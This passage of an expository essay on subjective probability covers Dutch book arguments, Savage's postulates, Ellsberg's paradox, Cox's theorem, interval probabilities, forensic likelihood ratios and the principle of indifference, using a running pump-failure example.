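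The answer depends on why the host opened door 3. In the usual version, he knows where the car is, always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, and chooses at random if he has two to choose from. Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, solves this version and several variants with one rule. If the possibilities were equally probable at first, their new probabilities are proportional to how probable each of them made the observed event. Here the observed event is that the host opens door 3 and it is empty:

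| If the car is behind | Host knows and avoids the car | Host opens door 2 or 3 at random |
|---|---:|---:|
| Door 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Door 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Door 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability that switching wins | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The contestant sees the same empty room whether the host knows where the car is or opens a door at random. A host who knows had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, so his choice is evidence for door 2. A random choice provides no such evidence. In another of Rosenthal's variants, a tired host opens the lowest-numbered door he can. If he opens door 3, the car must be behind door 2, so switching wins.

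The common mistake is to rule out door 3 and split the probability equally between the other two. Grünwald (2014), in *Updating Probabilities*, describes this as working in a "naive space", which lists only where the car might be. A larger space also lists what the host would do in each case, and the ordinary rule for conditional probability gives the right answer in that space.

*Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example in which someone throws a fair die and announces either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6", choosing at random when both are true. After hearing "1, 2, 3 or 4", a listener who merely crosses out 5 and 6 gives a 3 a probability of 1/4. The correct value is 1/6, because a 1 always leads to this announcement and a 3 does so only half the time. Crossing out cannot be correct for both announcements, however the speaker chooses between them, because the speaker would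 have to make the first announcement every time a 3 came up and also make the second every time.

The same question applies to the pump records. If 15% is the right probability for each pump of this model and the pumps fail independently, a batch of 40 would have three failures or fewer about 13% of the time. A count of 3 in 40 would then be mildly surprising, and some evidence that the model is more reliable than that. But if the manufacturer had ten customers with 40 pumps each and passed on only the best record, the chance that this record showed three failures or fewer would be about 75%, so the same count would be very weak evidence.

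The engineer can ask the manufacturer how it chose the record. Often, however, nobody can list everything a source might have said and when it would have said it. *Updating Probabilities* adds that people may realize only afterwards that they needed the larger space. Under the requirement of total evidence, assessors can't ignore a selection effect they know about, but they still have to judge which others to look for.

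### Equal numbers on unequal knowledge

A probability of 15% could rest on data from 1,000 similar pumps or on an engineer's hunch about an untried design. *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, by Flage, Aven and colleagues, writes the probability of an event A given background knowledge K as P(A | K). P(A | K1) can equal P(A | K2) even if K1 contains good models and plenty of data and K2 contains almost nothing.

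Aven gives two examples from the offshore oil industry. In the first, an analyst in the 1970s gives a 1% probability that a diver will develop health problems over the next 30 years, because nothing strongly suggests otherwise. Many divers did become seriously ill. The 1% may have been reasonable given what the analyst knew, but it was a mistake to report it without adding that hardly anyone understood what diving does to the body over decades. In the second example, analysts use historical data to give a 10% probability of a leak at an ageing installation, assuming that a new maintenance programme will work. The operations managers worry that it might not, and the 10% does not reflect that worry.

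The strength of someone's knowledge also affects how much a new result changes their probability. Someone might assign a probability of 1/2 both to heads on an ordinary coin and to "success" on an unfamiliar device with two possible results. Flage and colleagues mention the statistician Dennis Lindley's suggestion to write the coin's probability as 100/200 and the device's as 1/2, so that larger numbers show greater confidence. With a standard updating formula, one success changes 1/2 to 2/3, but one head changes 100/200 only to 101/201.

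Defenders of ordinary probability can therefore reply that an assessor can express how strong the knowledge is by stating what the probability would become after various new findings. For a single bet that a person must accept or refuse immediately, only the present number matters. But someone who can wait, run a test or buy a second pump would also like to know how easily that number might change, and most reports leave this out.

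### Ratings and tests of assumptions

One remedy is to rate the knowledge and report the rating beside the probability. Under the criteria that Flage and colleagues describe, knowledge is weak if any one of these is true:

- The assumptions are strong simplifications.
- Data are missing or unreliable.
- Experts disagree.
- People understand the phenomena poorly, or the models predict badly.

The knowledge behind a probability is rated strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree and the models are accurate enough. Knowledge between weak and strong is rated medium. The engineer has 1,000 pumps on record, but if the 15% is based on the assumption that site conditions make no difference, that may be a major simplification, and one such flaw is enough for a rating of "weak". The rating is also a judgment, and there is no rule for combining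 "15%" with "weak", but it does give the manager a reason to ask questions.

Another remedy is to test each assumption by asking how likely it is to be wrong and how much the result would change if it were. The real assessment of the gas plant assumed that if a passing ship hit a tanker at the quay, the escaping gas would ignite immediately. That assumption needs good evidence because it has a large effect on the result. In Aven's simplified model, immediate ignition does not harm the neighbours, so the expected number of deaths is 0 if immediate ignition is certain, 0.0056 with his probability of 0.3, and 0.008 if it never happens.

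Sometimes the assessor can turn an assumption into an uncertain event. Suppose that the leak in Aven's second example has a probability of 10% if the maintenance programme works and 40% if it does not, and that the analysts are 80% sure that it will work. The probability of a leak is then 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 16%, which takes the managers' worry into account. The assessor cannot do this for every assumption, because the 80% also rests on assumptions. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) tells its experts to list any uncertainty they cannot put into numbers and to present the result as conditional on their assumptions about it. Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) set out this advice in *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, and also accept that no analysis can include "unknown unknowns".

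### Intervals

An assessor who finds 15% too exact could give a range, such as 7.5% to 30%, called an imprecise or interval probability. Aven, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Risk Analysis Foundations*, explain that an interval from 0.05 to 0.3 means that the assessor is unwilling to be more precise. It does not mean that the true probability lies inside the interval, since on the subjective reading there is no true probability. In terms of the urn, an interval from 0.2 to 0.5 means that the event seems at least as probable as drawing one particular ball from five, and at most as probable as drawing one particular ball from two.

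The case for intervals is that weak information does not support an exact number, and a range can show this. Experts may also find a range easier to agree on. If they agree how the pump's probability of failure depends on the amount of sand in the water, but disagree about how much sand there will be, they can calculate the probability for the least and the most sand and accept the two results as limits.

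Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, adds a mathematical argument. He considers a statistician who has data but no prior information about some unknown quantity, such as a long-run failure rate. Any method that turns the data into an exact probability distribution over the possible rates will often give a high probability to some false hypotheses, a defect known as false confidence. A simple example is the statement "the rate is not between 14.999% and 15.001%". If the true rate is 15%, the statement is false, but a spread-out distribution will give it a probability close to 1. A defender of exact probabilities can answer that anyone unsure of the rate ought to bet against so narrow a range. Martin responds that the defect also affects hypotheses that look ordinary. He grants, however, that complete ignorance is arguably rare in practice, and the engineer with three sets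 of records is not completely ignorant.

The main objection to intervals is that they replace one doubtful number with two. An analyst who cannot justify a probability of 15% may also be unable to justify ending the range at 30%. Flage and colleagues report that assessors need a lot of training to think in intervals, and that many do not see the benefit.

An interval may also fail to settle a decision. Suppose a standby pump costs $2,000 and would prevent a loss of $10,000 if the new pump failed. Buying it is worthwhile on average if the probability of failure is above 20%. An engineer who puts the probability at 15% can decide against buying it, but because the interval "7.5% to 30%" includes 20%, an engineer who gives that interval needs more information or a further rule to decide. Lindley and others conclude that "probability is perfect" and that the only difficulty is measuring people's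 probabilities, so the remedy is to measure them better.

Flage and colleagues accept this when the person who assesses the probabilities also makes the decision. But usually an analyst assesses them for somebody else, who cannot see how weakly supported they are. Flage and colleagues recommend giving exact probabilities with a description of K, and adding intervals where the information naturally has that form. This seems right for the pump, because the manager can use the 15% to decide, and the range shows that better information might reverse the decision.

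EFSA uses ranges when a full probability would take more work than the decision needs. In its 2026 opinion, *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm*, experts chose among three levels of certainty for conclusions with limited evidence: more than 50%, 66% to 100%, and 90% to 100%. They first judged alone, then explained their reasons to each other and agreed on a range. An earlier EFSA report on a disease of sheep and goats, *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring*, states that its ranges came from consensus after discussion, not from precise calculation. Benford and colleagues defend using numbers because different people understand words such as "likely" differently. If experts offer only words, the decision-makers, who know less about the evidence, have to guess the numbers themselves.

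### Forensic science and events that happen once

A court has to decide whether this defendant left this bloodstain, a single event that either happened or did not. Lindley, whom Biedermann quotes, asked which series of cases could be used to express the probability of guilt as a frequency. Should one imagine the same trial with a different jury, or count all Scottish trials, or only those for the same offence? Many forensic scientists have therefore adopted subjective probability, although others distrust it as arbitrary.

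Taroni and colleagues were responding to expressions of that distrust, such as a 2016 article in which Kaplan and others called for less subjectivity and for objective probabilities. They argue that someone who assigns a subjective probability makes full use of frequencies but treats them as part of K. Suppose that one person in 1,000 in a sample from some population has a certain DNA profile. To conclude that the unknown culprit has it with probability 1 in 1,000, a scientist has to add that the culprit belongs to the population and that nothing else relevant is known about him. This last premise is a judgment about the case that no database can supply. If a witness has described the culprit as a member of a group in which the profile is more common, the premise is false and the scientist has to change the number.

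Experts often report a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the prosecution's account is true divided by its probability if that account is false. The factor of ten in the medical screening example was a likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the posterior odds, which suggests dividing the work so that the court supplies the prior odds and the expert supplies the ratio.

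Biedermann objects to a proposal that DNA experts should develop guidelines for "objectively computing prior odds" that unidentified remains belong to a particular missing person. In his view, those odds depend on the other evidence, and the official who has to decide should set them. The expert can at most show how the conclusion would vary over a range of prior odds. Biedermann makes an exception for scientists who act on their own conclusions, as some coroners do.

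Lund and Iyer (2017) argue in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* that if probabilities are personal, so is the likelihood ratio, and that under Bayesian theory jurors should use their own. They show that the ratio depends on which alternatives a juror considers. Suppose a DNA profile is certain to match if the defendant left the stain, matches an unrelated person with probability 1 in a million, and matches the defendant's brother with probability 1 in 1,000. An expert who considers only unrelated people reports a ratio of one million. A juror who thinks that, if the defendant is innocent, there is a 1% probability that the brother left the stain should use a ratio of about 91,000.

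Lund and Iyer, who work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, would allow experts to report a likelihood ratio. But they ask experts to show how widely it varies across all the statistical models that meet a stated standard of reasonableness, and to repeat this with stricter and looser standards. Some Bayesians reply that a range around a likelihood ratio makes no sense, because the expert's calculation already accounts for all their uncertainty. A single ratio can fairly describe the expert's own opinion, but it is less helpful to a juror, who needs to know whether another competent expert would have reported 1,000 instead of a million.

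*The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) proposes that jurors treat the expert's opinion as evidence and weigh it using validation data, the results of tests on samples of known origin. Suppose a laboratory reported "a ratio of at least one million" for 900 of 1,000 pairs of samples from the same source, and for 3 of 1,000 pairs from different sources. A juror with no other information about the laboratory could reasonably multiply the odds of a common source by 0.9/0.003, or 300, when the expert reports such a ratio. Like the contestant who asks how the host chose a door, this juror considers how the report came about. Lund and Iyer point out that choosing test samples that resemble the ones in the case is subjective too.

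## Making the numbers consistent

Suppose a second engineer at the water-treatment plant gives the new pump a probability of 0.30 of failing within a year and 0.80 of not failing. Either number could be reasonable by itself, but they add up to 1.10, and the rules of probability require a total of 1. If probabilities are opinions, it isn't obvious why they should obey those rules. De Finetti derived the rules from bets, and Savage derived them from choices between actions. Cox derived them from requirements on consistent reasoning, in a theorem that Jaynes relied on.

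### De Finetti's betting argument

De Finetti (1931), in *Sobre el significado subjetivo de la probabilidad*, a Spanish translation of an Italian paper, imagines a banker who takes bets. The banker sets a price for a ticket that pays $1 if an event occurs, and must then buy or sell as many tickets at that price as customers want. Because the customers choose which side to take, the banker has a reason to name the price he believes in. Donald Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, compares him to a share dealer who has to value a share without knowing whether the customer wants to buy or sell.

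If the second engineer runs the bank, a customer can sell him a ticket on "the pump fails" for 30 cents and a ticket on "it does not fail" for 80 cents. He pays $1.10 for the two, and exactly one of them will pay him $1, so he loses 10 cents whether or not the pump fails. If his prices were 30 and 60 cents, the customer would buy both tickets for 90 cents and collect $1. A set of bets that is certain to lose one side money is called a Dutch book, and prices are coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

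De Finetti's example is a contest in which two of the competitors, A and B, are Italian. The banker charges 60 lire for a ticket that pays 100 lire if A wins, and 20 lire for a similar ticket on B. Together these tickets pay out exactly when an Italian wins, so a ticket on an Italian victory must cost 80 lire. If the banker charges only 75, a customer can buy that ticket, sell the banker the other two for 80, and keep 5 lire. If A or B wins, the 100 lire the customer receives covers the 100 lire he owes.

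The same reasoning applies to any two events A and B that cannot both occur. If P(A or B) is less than P(A) + P(B), the customer buys the single ticket and sells the pair. If it is more, he does the reverse. Either way the payouts cancel and he keeps the difference. Only P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) prevents this, which proves the addition rule. A ticket on an event that is certain to happen must cost exactly $1, because any other price guarantees one side a profit. Prices also cannot be negative, because the banker would then be paying customers to take a ticket that cannot lose them money.

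De Finetti also proved the converse, that obeying the rules is enough to avoid a sure loss. Suppose the engineer changes his prices to 30 and 70 cents, and a customer buys a ticket on failure. The customer gains 70 cents if the pump fails and loses 30 cents if it does not. Weighted by the engineer's probabilities, these amounts sum to 0.30 × 70 − 0.70 × 30 = 0. The weighted total is 0 for every combination of bets at coherent prices, so no combination can guarantee the customer a gain. Gillies calls the two results the Ramsey–De Finetti theorem, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that Ramsey mentioned the danger of a sure loss only in passing.

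The proof covers any finite number of events. Most mathematicians follow Kolmogorov in extending the addition rule to infinite lists, but de Finetti objected, partly because nobody bets on infinitely many events. The extended rule is also incompatible with regarding all the positive whole numbers as equally probable. Their probabilities would have to add up to 1, but the total is 0 if each probability is 0 and infinite if each is any larger equal amount. De Finetti considered such an opinion coherent and kept to the finite rule.

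### Conditional bets and new evidence

A conditional bet is called off, and the money returned, if a stated condition is not met. Suppose an assessor gives a probability of 1/5 that a pump will fail, 1/5 that tomorrow's test will detect vibration, and 1/10 that both will happen. These are the starting numbers in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*. How much should she pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the pump fails, if the bet is called off when the test detects no vibration?

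She can build this bet from ordinary tickets. For 10 cents she buys a ticket that pays $1 if the test detects vibration and the pump fails. For 40 cents she buys another that pays 50 cents if the test detects no vibration. For a total of 50 cents, she gets $1 if the test detects vibration and the pump fails, nothing if it detects vibration and the pump doesn't fail, and her 50 cents back if it detects no vibration. This is the conditional bet, so her price for it must also be 50 cents, and any other price would expose her to a Dutch book. In general, the price of a $1 bet on A, conditional on B, must be P(A and B) / P(B). De Finetti proved this usual formula for conditional probability, which Kolmogorov adopted as a definition.

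All these prices are for bets made today. Bayesians add that if the test detects vibration tomorrow, her new probability of failure should be 50%, the same as her old conditional probability. The philosophers David Lewis and Paul Teller argued for this with another Dutch book. Suppose she plans to change it to 30% instead, and an opponent knows this. Today the opponent sells her the conditional bet for 50 cents and a 4-cent ticket that pays 20 cents if the test detects vibration.

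If there is no vibration, the conditional bet is off and she has lost the 4 cents she paid for the vibration ticket. If there is vibration, the opponent buys a ticket on failure from her at her new price of 30 cents. She now holds one ticket on failure and owes the payout on another, so the two payouts cancel whether or not the pump fails. She paid 50 cents for the first ticket and received 30 for the second. The vibration ticket pays her 20 cents, which covers the difference, but she has still lost the 4 cents it cost her.

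This argument needs more assumptions than the argument for addition. The assessor has to have a plan, the opponent has to know it, and both have to know what she might learn. J. Dmitri Gallow calls the assumptions about possible evidence "non-trivial" in the abstract of *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019), on PhilArchive. The usual assumption is that the things she might learn exclude each other. The die announcements "1, 2, 3 or 4" and "3, 4, 5 or 6" don't, because both are true if the die shows a 3. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, accepts the Dutch book argument for the ordinary rules but leaves open whether there is one for updating.

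De Finetti did not think people always had to follow their old conditional probabilities. Berkovitz explains that de Finetti distinguished updating an opinion, which Bayes' rule covers, from changing it, for instance after noticing a careless assumption. "There is nothing of which one cannot repent!" he said. The Dutch book argument therefore applies to a person who plans to depart from her conditional probabilities, but not to one who has second thoughts.

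### Belief and money

Betting prices depend on what money is worth to the assessor as well as on what she believes. Suppose she thinks failure has a probability of 15%, but a failure would cost her a bonus and make an extra dollar worth twice as much to her. She would pay about 26 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a failure, because a 15% probability of gaining 74 cents, counted double, balances an 85% probability of losing 26 cents. For the same reason, she would pay about 74 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if there is no failure. Her prices are coherent, but reading them as probabilities would suggest that she thinks failure has a probability of 26%.

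The decision theorist Robert Nau made this objection in *De Finetti Was Right: Probability Does Not Exist* (2001). He showed that betting prices combine a person's probabilities with the relative value of money in different situations, and that no one can separate the two from the bets alone. He still sided with de Finetti, because the prices must be coherent either way. But the objection is serious if the theory is supposed to measure belief.

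De Finetti initially proposed keeping the stakes small, so that no bet makes much difference to the assessor's wealth. That deals with fear of large losses, but it does not help here, because even one extra cent is worth more to her if the pump fails. Ramsey proposed stakes measured in utility, a number for how much a person values an outcome. Gillies thinks nobody can measure this satisfactorily and doubts that there is a good way to compare an hour's swimming with an hour's reading. It is more practical to question people who have nothing else at stake. De Finetti later preferred to measure probabilities with scoring rules, which penalize inaccurate forecasts and involve no opponent.

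The philosopher Alan Hájek points out that incoherent people can also be certain to win. If customers buy both of the second engineer's tickets instead of selling them to him, he takes in $1.10 and pays out $1. So the possibility of a certain loss does not seem to prove him irrational. Berkovitz replies that a coherent person can also accept a free gift, without risking the corresponding loss.

Another objection is that losing money is a practical problem, whereas the question was what to believe. *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen, 2001) points out that Dutch book arguments and arguments like Savage's both depend on connecting beliefs to preferences, and that preferences do not clearly belong to the theory of knowledge. According to Berkovitz, de Finetti would have rejected this separation of practical questions from questions about belief, because he regarded probabilities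 as tools for coping with uncertainty, and incoherent probabilities are worse tools. People who do not share that view have more reason to look at Cox's argument, which involves no preferences.

### Savage's postulates

De Finetti also tried to do without prices. In the 1931 paper he assumed only that a person can say which of two events is more probable, and that these comparisons are consistent. They must not run in a circle, no uncertain event can be more probable than a certain one or less probable than an impossible one, and adding the same separate alternative to both events must not reverse a comparison. In his example, someone thinks Roma is more likely than Ambrosiana (now Inter Milan) to win the football championship, and Lazio more likely than Milan. That person must also think a team from Rome is more likely to win than a team from Milan.

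These conditions are not quite enough to guarantee that numbers exist. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg found comparisons that satisfy all of them but fit no set of probabilities. Suppose that exactly one of five pumps, A to E, will be the first to fail, and that someone makes these judgments about which it will be:

- "A or C" is more probable than "D".
- "A or D" is more probable than "B or C".
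- "C or D" is more probable than "A or E".
- "B or E" is more probable than "A, C or D".

If the five pumps had probabilities, adding up the four inequalities would put A, C and D twice and B and E once on each side, so the same total would have to be greater than itself. De Finetti avoided the problem by assuming that the person could also compare events with draws from a large set of equally probable cases, such as balls in an urn. Anyone who makes these comparisons for the five pumps will have to give up at least one of the four judgments.

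Savage built such a requirement into his postulates. He started from preferences between actions, each of which has some result in every possible state of the world. In outline, he required the following:

- The person can compare any two actions, and the preferences do not run in a circle.
- If two actions have the same results whenever an event does not occur, the preference between them depends only on their results when it does occur. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
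- Learning that an event has occurred does not change which results the person prefers.
- If the person would rather win a prize on event A than on event B, the size of the prize makes no difference.
- The person prefers at least one result to another.
- If the person prefers one action to another, it is possible to divide the world into events so improbable that changing the result in any one of them would not reverse the preference.

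A further, technical postulate covers actions with infinitely many possible results.

Savage illustrated the sure-thing principle with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy it even though he does not know who will win.

Savage's theorem states that anyone who satisfies the postulates ranks actions as if by calculating their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's utility multiplied by its probability. The person's preferences determine the probabilities exactly, and the utilities except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with temperature. As with Savage's bag of balls, preferences between bets with the same prize show which event the person finds more probable. The sure-thing principle ensures that adding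 the same alternative to both events does not reverse the comparison.

The postulate about very improbable events then turns comparisons into numbers. Ten tosses of a coin have 1,024 possible sequences, which most people find equally probable. Suppose the engineer would rather bet on a pump failure than on a list of 153 of these sequences, but would rather bet on a list of 154 than on a failure. Her probability of failure is then between 14.94% and 15.04%, and more tosses would narrow this range.

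Savage's theorem separates belief from value by assuming that a prize is equally desirable in every state of the world. The economist Robert Aumann questioned this assumption in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man might prefer winning $100 if she survives to winning $100 on a coin toss simply because money would mean little to him without her. Under Savage's theory, that preference would mean he considers her survival more probable than heads. Savage agreed that the difficulty was serious and said he would live with it until something better came along. So Nau's objection to de Finetti applies to Savage as well.

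### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, described choices that many people make and that Savage's postulates forbid. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and people choose between bets on its colour:

| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
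| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people would rather bet on "red" than on "black", because they know that 30 balls are red and there may be no black ones. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know that 60 balls are black or yellow.

No probabilities fit both choices. Preferring "red" to "black" implies that P(red) is greater than P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that P(black) + P(yellow) is greater than P(red) + P(yellow), and so that P(black) is greater than P(red). The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, "red" and "black" both pay nothing, and the other two bets both pay $100. The yellow result is the same within each pair, so it should not affect the choice, and without it the two pairs are identical.

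Savage could reply that his theory is about how people should choose, and that mistakes in arithmetic do not refute arithmetic. Ellsberg had anticipated this reply, and reported that some thoughtful people kept to their choices even after he had explained the conflict with the postulates, and that Savage was one of them when Ellsberg last tested him.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa offered a better defence of the postulates. Suppose someone tosses a coin after the draw and takes "red" on heads and "black or yellow" on tails. This plan has a 50% probability of winning, whatever the colour of the ball. The same is true of taking "black" on heads and "red or yellow" on tails. The two plans are therefore equally good, although a typical chooser prefers the first plan's bet to the second's on both heads and tails.

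A person who dislikes unknown proportions can answer that the coin removes the feature they dislike, so the plans may be equal even if the bets are not. This attitude seems coherent enough in the everyday sense, and it resembles giving black an interval from 0 to 2/3 instead of a single probability. Savage's postulates give conditions for having exact probabilities, but they do not prove that everyone must want them.

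### Cox's theorem

In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes used a theorem Richard Cox published in 1946 to design an imaginary robot that reasons about plausibility. The robot represents the plausibility of each statement by a single real number, and its numbers must agree qualitatively with common sense. For example, information that makes a statement more plausible must make its denial less plausible. If the robot can reach a conclusion in more than one way, each way must give the same number.

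Jaynes argued that the plausibility of "A and B" should depend on only two numbers, the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A. To judge whether a pump will take in sand and wear out, the robot judges whether it will take in sand, and then whether it would wear out if it did. Write F(x, y) for the rule that combines the two numbers. To judge whether the pump will take in sand, wear out and stop, the robot can combine the first two judgments and add the third, or combine the last two and put the first in front. Consistency requires

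F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)).

Averaging fails this test. With 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, averaging the first two gives 0.3, and averaging that with 0.8 gives 0.55. Averaging the last two first gives 0.6, and averaging that with 0.2 gives 0.4. Multiplication passes because (xy)z = x(yz). Cox proved that if F is also smooth and increases with both inputs, it must be multiplication on a suitable scale.

A similar argument shows that, on the scale that makes F multiplication, the numbers x for a statement and y for its denial must satisfy x^m + y^m = 1 for some positive m. If the robot uses x^m in place of x, the numbers for a statement and its denial add up to 1, and multiplication still works. The addition rule follows. Some of this is convention. A robot that gave failure 0.6 and no failure 0.8 could be using the square roots of the ordinary probabilities 0.36 and 0.64. By Cox's argument, this scale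 is unusual but would be a mistake only if the robot used those numbers as betting prices.

De Finetti had reached a similar result for addition in 1931. The Italian actuary Medolaghi had studied a possible correction to the addition rule, under which two exclusive events with probabilities x and y have a combined probability of x + y + axy, where a is a constant. If a is 1, each side of a fair coin has a probability of about 0.414, because 0.414 + 0.414 + 0.172 = 1. De Finetti showed that this rule, and any other rule with a few natural properties, is ordinary addition on a different scale rather than a correction to it.

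The computer scientist Joseph Halpern found a gap in Cox's argument in 1999. The proof needs the equation for F to hold for all numbers x, y and z in a range, but if the list of possibilities is finite, the robot can compare the two calculations in only a finite number of cases. Halpern constructed an example with 12 possibilities in which the plausibilities satisfy Cox's stated conditions, yet no change of scale turns them into probabilities.

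Defenders of the theorem reply that Jaynes wanted one set of rules for every problem. A robot that can reason about 12 possibilities can also reason about them together with a long series of coin tosses. The tosses supply plausibilities as close as anyone likes to any three numbers, and Halpern's assignment has no consistent extension to the larger problem. Adding the tosses also rules out the odd judgments about the five pumps. This is a good reply for anyone who wants a general method of reasoning, but someone concerned with only one small problem has not yet contradicted themselves.

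The assumption that a single number can represent plausibility is harder to defend. People who make Ellsberg's choices, or who prefer intervals, do not accept it, and Cox's theorem gives them no reason to. The theorem also does not support Jaynes's further requirement that the same information should always lead to the same number.

### The charge of arbitrariness

The three derivations have different weaknesses, but they lead to the same rules, and those rules allow some very strange opinions. Berkovitz quotes Hájek's complaint that de Finetti's theory is permissive, "licensing doxastic states that we would normally call crazy" (doxastic states are states of belief). In Hájek's example, someone gives a probability of 0.999 to the president turning into a prairie dog. As long as this person gives 0.001 to the president not turning into one, and adjusts their other opinions to match, nobody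 can make a Dutch book against them.

Coherence also allows the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of heads, tails is "due". A gambler could assign these probabilities to two tosses of an ordinary coin:

| | Second toss heads | Second toss tails |
|---|---:|---:|
| First toss heads | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| First toss tails | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The four numbers add up to 1, and each toss by itself has a 50% probability of heads. By Bayes' rule, however, the gambler's probability of tails after a first head is 0.4 / 0.5, or 80%. He is incoherent only if he also says that the first toss makes no difference to the second. If he believes that heads and tails even out, his numbers represent that belief correctly.

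De Finetti knew that coherence had this limit, and in *On the Probability Concept* (1933) he compared it to logic. If Socrates is a tree and trees are snakes, then Socrates is a snake, and it is not the logician's job to say whether Socrates is a tree. In the 1931 paper he considered the objection that if everything is subjective, everything must be arbitrary and no law can hold. He answered that the rules of probability are such laws, since anyone who breaks them is open to a sure loss. That refutes the claim that no law can hold, but it does not help against the prairie-dog believer, who breaks none of the rules.

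### What de Finetti required besides coherence

Several scholars think that the usual picture of de Finetti leaves out half of his view. Berkovitz argues that it confuses what a probability is with how a person should arrive at one. In his later work, de Finetti told assessors to think about every aspect of a problem, imagine how things might go, compare the case with others and look for the reasons behind other people's estimates. He called it superficial to treat a choice as "subjective, and therefore arbitrary", and so as needing little effort. He was equally critical of people who apply a standard procedure to avoid thinking. Dawid and Galavotti (2009), in *De Finetti's Subjectivism, Objective Probability, and the Empirical Validation of Probability Assessments*, write that he was against "objectivism", not objectivity. D'Agostini similarly argues that anyone who assesses subjective probabilities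 responsibly has to take everything relevant into account, including that other people might give different odds.

A sentence in Angelini and Maturo's *On the Dichotomy between the Psychological or Empirical Aspect of Subjective Probability* (2016) seems to contradict all this. They write that for subjectivists the choice among coherent opinions is "free and arbitrary", whereas for objectivists only one choice can be right. The sentence comes from the first section of de Finetti's 1931 paper, though they do not put it in quotation marks.

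The sentence is less damaging in context. De Finetti used mathematics to identify the coherent opinions and left the choice among them to practice, good sense and each person's judgment. He also wanted to persuade readers who believed in objective probability that they could accept his mathematics anyway. Here, "arbitrary" can simply mean that mathematics does not determine the choice. Two years later he wrote that the choice had "motives and criteria" that people could discuss and analyse, such as symmetry in games and observed frequencies in statistics.

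Even so, the sentence is hard to dismiss as a slip. De Finetti also refused to call the lottery numerologist mistaken. Berkovitz, drawing mostly on the later writings, reports that de Finetti still considered coherence the only universal requirement on probabilities. He urged people to use evidence carefully because it would make their probabilities more useful, but he gave no test that could show that someone who had thought hard about the evidence had still drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

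De Finetti's advice lets us ask what evidence the prairie-dog believer has, how often anything similar has happened, and why nobody else expects it. If the believer has not considered these questions, the 0.999 is careless, and we can say so. But if the believer has considered them all and still sincerely says 0.999, de Finetti had no further objection in advance. Berkovitz, Dawid and Galavotti are therefore right that he did not invite people to pick any number they liked, but Hájek is right that de Finetti's theory does not condemn everyone we would call crazy.

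Coherence rules out combinations of opinions, but rarely a single number. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.999 to the president becoming a prairie dog can assign at most 0.001 to any theory of biology that says this is impossible. Most people trust biology far more than that, so they would have to give up the 0.999. Coherence allows a person to keep it, but only by rejecting much of what other people accept.

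With more ordinary opinions, the restrictions can be tight. Suppose the engineer gives a probability of 40% that the pump will take in sandy water, and a probability of 30% that it will fail if the water is sandy. Her overall probability of failure then has to be between 12% and 72%, depending on the probability she gives to failure in clean water. If that is 5%, the overall figure must be 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 15%. If she had said 25%, she has to change either that figure or at least one of the other three, but the rules don't determine which. To decide, she has to find out more about the water and the pumps.

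## Listing the possibilities and setting starting probabilities

If the pump is a new design, the engineer has no record of failures to consult, but she still needs starting probabilities. The oldest way to set them is to list the possibilities and give each the same probability.

In 1814, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined probability this way for cases "such as we may be equally undecided about" (translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). His definition relies on the rule that two possibilities have the same probability if no evidence favours one over the other. The economist John Maynard Keynes later named this rule the principle of indifference.

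### What the assessor knows about a die

The principle gives each face of an ordinary die a probability of 1/6. It works well because the assessor knows that the die is a cube of even material, that the thrower cannot control how it lands, and that the spots hardly affect its motion. If someone secretly swapped the numbers on two faces, nothing she knows about the throw would change, so her probabilities should not change. Only equal probabilities stay the same under every such swap.

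Someone who knew only that a die could land on six could list "six" and "not six" and give each a probability of 1/2. We give six a probability of 1/6 instead because we know that the die has six faces, all alike, and that "not six" covers five of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes having no evidence from having evenly balanced evidence, and doubts that the first ever happens outside artificial examples. Even someone who has never tossed a particular coin has seen other coins tossed and knows some physics. But, as de Finetti objected, somebody still has to judge that the evidence is balanced.

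The engineer knows of no symmetry like the die's. If she lists "the pump fails" and "the pump does not fail", the principle gives failure a probability of 1/2. If she lists "the motor fails first", "another part fails first" and "nothing fails", it gives failure 2/3. Both lists cover every possibility without overlap, and both answers are coherent.

### Squares and chords

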